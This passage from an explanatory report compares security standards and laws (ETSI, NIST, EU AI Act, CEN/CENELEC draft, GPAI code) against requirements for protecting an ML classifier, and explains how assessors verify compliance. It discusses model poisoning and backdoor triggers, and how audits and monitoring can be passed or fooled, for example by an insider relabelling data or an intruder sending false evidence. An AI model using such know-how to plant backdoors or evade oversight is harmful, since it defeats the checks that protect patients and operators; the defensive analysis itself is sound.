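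Where the provider does keep conversations, it can show its analysts summaries instead of the full text. A program sorts the conversations into topics, removes names and displays a topic only if it comes from at least, for example, 50 accounts. This would reveal a campaign that uses thousands of accounts, but not one person misusing a single account. For individual cases, the provider could let an analyst open a conversation only after an alarm and with a colleague's approval. If the alarm comes from the first detector alone, this still exposes 9,999 honest users, so the second automatic check should run before anyone reads a conversation.

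Deleting conversations after 30 days limits what a thief could steal from the log, but nobody could then review all of a campaign that lasted from May to July. Daily totals and the results of earlier checks provide some of the missing information. NIST's draft also lists differential privacy, which adds random noise to such totals so that they reveal very little about any one person.

### Researchers who look like attackers

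Someone who tests whether a model leaks its training data has to send the same queries as someone who wants to steal that data. Monitoring will therefore flag independent researchers, and a provider that closes their accounts may never learn what they would have found. Anthropic says that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so it tightened identity checks on all three. This was a sensible response, but it also burdens honest researchers.

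A safe harbour is a provider's public promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow certain rules. The provider might require them to register a project in advance, stay within an agreed number of queries and delete any personal data they extract. It would still log their queries, since an attacker could pose as a researcher, but it would respond to an alarm by calling the researcher instead of banning them. The provider should also promise not to secretly alter the model's answers, because a researcher who unknowingly received altered answers would publish measurements of a model that ordinary users never see.

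## How standards and laws state these requirements and how compliance is checked

A partner clinic that sends patients' X-rays to the hospital has little reason to trust security requirements that the hospital wrote for itself, but it can ask whether the hospital follows a public standard. EU law will also require providers of some systems to show that those systems are secure.

### ETSI's baseline

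ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) is a European standard adopted in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies don't have to follow it, but the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, expects them to refer to it in procurement and in their requirements for suppliers. A clinic could therefore make it a condition of its contract with the hospital.

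The table lists the provisions closest to each SPATIAL requirement. In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An API is an interface that programs use to send queries.

| SPATIAL requirement | ETSI: "shall" | ETSI: "should" |
|---|---|---|
| SEC.RQ.9: intact training data (MUST) | Track, authenticate and secure assets, with version control (5.2.1-2) | None specific |
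| SEC.RQ.10: intact model (MUST) | Release hashes of model components given to others (5.2.4-1.2) | None specific |
| SEC.RQ.11: minimum of parties (SHOULD) | No limit on their number | No limit on their number |
| SEC.RQ.12: isolation and monitoring (SHOULD) | Apply controls against attacks through the API (5.2.2-2); log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Analyse the logs (5.4.2-2) |
| SEC.RQ.13: secure training platform (MUST) | Create separate environments for development and tuning, with least privilege (5.2.2-3) | Have cloud contracts that support these rules (5.2.2-6) |
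| SEC.RQ.14: secure deployment platform (MUST) | Review access control and identify measures to secure models, data and APIs (5.2.2-1) | Be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) |
| SEC.RQ.15: verified outside inputs (SHOULD) | Document how and where public training data was obtained (5.2.4-2) | Record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date (5.2.4-2.1) |
| SEC.RQ.16: verified libraries (SHOULD) | Follow secure supply-chain processes (5.2.3-1); assess the risks of outside components (5.1.2-4) | None specific |

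The ETSI standard requires developers to release hashes, but it has no explicit provision for operators to check the files against them before loading a model. It doesn't call for a digital signature either, so a hospital that follows the standard still needs something like OpenSSF Model Signing.

The logging requirement has a similar gap. Log analysis is only recommended, so an operator can comply even if nobody reads the logs until after an attack.

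The provision on separate environments is much easier to test. It requires training data to be present only in the training and development environments, unless the data is based on public data. An assessor can search the inference server for files whose hashes match those in the hospital's manifest.

ETSI sets no limit on the number of parties. The nearest provisions limit what each one can do, by requiring least privilege in the development environments, suitable access control, and protection of sensitive data against unauthorised access. An AI system's permissions on other systems must also be limited to what its function requires (5.1.2-6). The required inventory covers assets and the connections between them, but not the companies and people who have access. A hospital with a hundred suppliers could therefore comply if it vetted each one and kept their access narrow. ETSI could at least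 have required a written reason for each party.

In other respects ETSI goes further than SPATIAL. It requires operators and developers to have a tested recovery plan, which none of the eight SPATIAL requirements covers, and to repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use. But it also requires them to ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" (5.1.2-2). No test can confirm that a system meets this requirement, and SPATIAL's original requirement for resilient models has the same problem.

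### NIST's overlays and least privilege

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls and their variations. An overlay adapts a selection of them to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes five overlays for AI, one each for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The hospital's classifier would fall under predictive AI.

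NIST builds each overlay in three steps:

1. It matches the attacks and defences in its own taxonomy, the one by Vassilev and colleagues, to controls in the catalogue.
2. It identifies the controls that an organisation presumably has already, because they belong to the baseline for systems of moderate importance.
3. It tailors the controls to the use case, by changing the wording, filling in a value that the catalogue leaves open or adding an explanation.

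The January 2026 outline applies these steps to least privilege, control AC-06 in the catalogue. NIST first links the control to data poisoning and model poisoning. It then notes that AC-06 is part of the moderate baseline, so the hospital should already apply it to staff accounts. Finally, NIST keeps the control's wording and adds an explanation that extends it to pipelines, services and AI agents. An assessor would apply the same rule to more accounts, such as the one used by the image-resizing program.

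The entry for AC-06 links the control only to poisoning. This list of attacks seems too short, because narrow access rights also make it harder to steal training data or weights.

Least privilege is one of eleven worked examples, of which five are in the moderate baseline and six would be additions. NIST left their wording unchanged and filled in a value for only one, the frequency of vulnerability scans. Organisations that already use the catalogue can therefore adopt the method easily, since their auditors know the controls, but the hospital would get more explanation than new rules. The controls nearest to SPATIAL's requirements for data and models, on integrity (SI-07) and provenance (SR-04), appear only as names in a list of candidates. The list also includes automatic voltage controls, which have no obvious connection with machine learning.

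The project is running late. NIST originally aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. At the beginning of December, NIST still had no public draft, only the concept paper and the January outline. It had renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October, because a presidential order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The outline keeps its old title, so anyone searching for it may need both names.

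### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike these standards, the EU AI Act is binding. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk AI systems must make them resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

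Article 15 uses "model poisoning" only for tampering with pre-trained components used in training, such as a base model from a hub. If an intruder replaced the finished classifier on its way to the inference server, this would violate SEC.RQ.10, but Article 15 covers it only through the general duty of resilience. That duty refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is also unclear how far it covers a radiologist who falsifies labels with her own account.

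Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law adopted in July to simplify the Act, cites delays in preparing standards as one reason for changing it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

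If the hospital sold its classifier to other hospitals, the software would be a medical device, so the later date would normally apply. The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product-specific rules give equivalent protection. Makers of medical devices may therefore have fewer duties under the Act.

### The missing cybersecurity standard

Article 15 doesn't specify which measures are enough; a harmonised standard is supposed to do that. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirement of the Act.

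The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. On 7 May they sent the draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to their members for comment, and they scheduled its publication for 12 January 2027. DIN, the German standards body, invited public comments until 15 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Publication alone won't create the presumption of conformity, because the standard must also be cited afterward.

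The draft covers the attacks in the same order as Article 15. For data poisoning, for example, it has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the attack ("control" here means limiting the damage). Other clauses cover tests of resistance to poisoning, pass criteria and documentation. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another one and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is necessary because no defence against poisoning works for every model, but it makes the quality of the result depend on how critically somebody reads the justification.

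The draft does not cover ordinary computer security. The hospital could follow the whole draft and still let an intruder with a stolen password into the training server, so it needs other standards for SEC.RQ.13 and SEC.RQ.14. ETSI has published one for AI computing platforms, which covers protecting models and data in storage, in transit and in use.

The new standard may also be published with known faults. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) exceptionally allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the comment stage has a positive result. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. This seems a reasonable trade-off when providers have no standard, but early users should also read the comments, if they are available.

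Related standards are at different stages. The quality management standard was finished first, and BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition in July. The logging standard, like the cybersecurity standard, went out as a draft in May. A provider preparing now can therefore base its paperwork on a finished standard but has to choose its defences against poisoning without one.

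### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. They can use the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply.

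A provider that signs has to write down which attackers its security should withstand, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. Its measures should then meet that goal. For weights that the provider has not released, the code includes:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- encryption in storage and in transit
- a review, at least every six months, of which people and programs have access
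- a limit on the number of people who can reach the weights through a less protected interface.

The last measure is the closest counterpart to SEC.RQ.11 in any of these documents, although it sets no maximum. The code also mentions checking training data for signs of tampering, but most of its security measures are meant to prevent theft. A model is exempt from them if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it. That reasoning doesn't apply to integrity, because a backdoor in a modest language model can still harm a hospital that uses the model to draft reports.

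### Who does the checking

Under the AI Act, the provider checks its own system for most of the uses that the Act lists, including software that screens job applicants. It compares its documentation with the requirements and signs a declaration of conformity. For many medical devices, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government, must examine the product. A hospital that sold its classifier would usually need this examination.

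Self-declaration is quick and cheap, and the provider's engineers know the system better than any outside assessor. But they also have a strong incentive to find it compliant. Authorities can ask for the documentation later, but they might not do so until something has gone wrong.

ETSI planned a separate specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformance to its standard. According to Wired-Gov, it was still in development in January 2026. ETSI has a similar specification for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras. Under it, the manufacturer states which provisions the device meets and describes how. A tester first checks whether the description would satisfy each provision, then whether the device matches the description.

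Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security considers test results comparable when assessors use ETSI's method. A shared method is even more important for AI systems, because ETSI's provisions contain phrases such as "appropriate measures" and "proportionate protections". Without one, one assessor might accept a monthly log review while another might require automatic alarms.

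### What an assessor would ask for

An assessor needs documents to learn what the hospital claims to do, and tests to find out whether it does it. For the X-ray classifier, the evidence might look like this:

| Requirement | Documents and records | What the assessor can try |
|---|---|---|
| SEC.RQ.9 | Signed manifests and the log of image changes | Pick ten training images at random and trace each one back to its clinic |
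| SEC.RQ.10 | Model signature and the server's record of checks | Compare the running model's hash with the version that passed the tests |
| SEC.RQ.11 | Register of parties, with reasons and end dates | Export all accounts and look for any that are not in the register |
| SEC.RQ.12 | Access tiers, query log and past alarms | Send a burst of artificial images and time the security team's response |
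| SEC.RQ.13 | Report of the last attempted break-in by hired testers, with dates of repairs | Try a training-server login that belonged to a former employee |
| SEC.RQ.14 | List of people and programs that can change the deployed model | Try to replace the model from a doctor's account |
| SEC.RQ.15 | Contracts with suppliers and records of rejected inputs | Submit a dataset with an unknown signature |
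| SEC.RQ.16 | Lock file and bill of materials | Compare both with the packages installed on the servers |

Records of failures are often the most useful evidence. If the hospital's training job has not rejected a file in two years, either every file was valid or the check isn't running. A record of one rejected file, with a note on who investigated it and what they found, is better evidence than a policy document.

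Assessors usually examine a sample, so they can miss skipped checks. Suppose the hospital ran 200 training jobs last year and the assessor picks 30. If 20 jobs skipped the signature check, the assessor has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one of them. If an intruder switched off the check for a single job, the chance is 15%. A program that examined all 200 records would find that job, provided that the intruder could not change the records.

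October's malicious version of LiteLLM was available for less than two hours, so a yearly audit would almost certainly have taken place on another day. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. Its specification TS 104 008 describes continuous assessment. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, explains this as ongoing collection of evidence with automated checks.

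At the hospital, a program could compare the installed packages with the lock file every hour and send the result to the assessor. This would catch a forgotten update much sooner than an annual visit. But the systems being assessed produce the evidence, so an intruder who controls the training server could send false results. The assessor should still visit occasionally and take some measurements independently.

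### Passing every check with a poisoned model

The assessor would also miss the technician who relabels scans before the clinic signs its manifest. The ten images the assessor traces did come from the right clinic, and the hospital passes every row of the table even though its classifier is poisoned.

The standards bodies largely concede that compliance doesn't prove security. ETSI notes that developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training "(if at all)", and that AI systems will remain at higher risk despite the controls. CEN and CENELEC say their draft can't guarantee protection against every attack.

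Testing the model directly gives only limited assurance. Suppose the assessor suspects a backdoor whose trigger is a square of three by three pixels, each black or white. There are 2⁹ = 512 such patterns, and each fits in 510 × 510 = 260,100 positions on an image of 512 × 512 pixels, which makes about 133 million possible triggers. At 20 images a second, trying them all on a single X-ray would take 77 days, and the real trigger might be grey, larger or a normal part of the picture. Cleverer searches are much faster, but they may miss a backdoor they weren't designed to find.

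The checks are still useful despite this objection. They rule out that a storage administrator altered the images later or that an intruder swapped the finished model, as long as the keys and platforms were secure. An assessor should therefore certify a narrow claim, such as "this server runs the model trained on version 12 of the dataset", rather than "protected against poisoning". A clinic that reads the narrow claim knows it still has to ask who labelled the images.

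The assessor can also run a recovery drill. She names a clinic and a month and times how long the hospital takes to withdraw every affected model and restore an earlier one.
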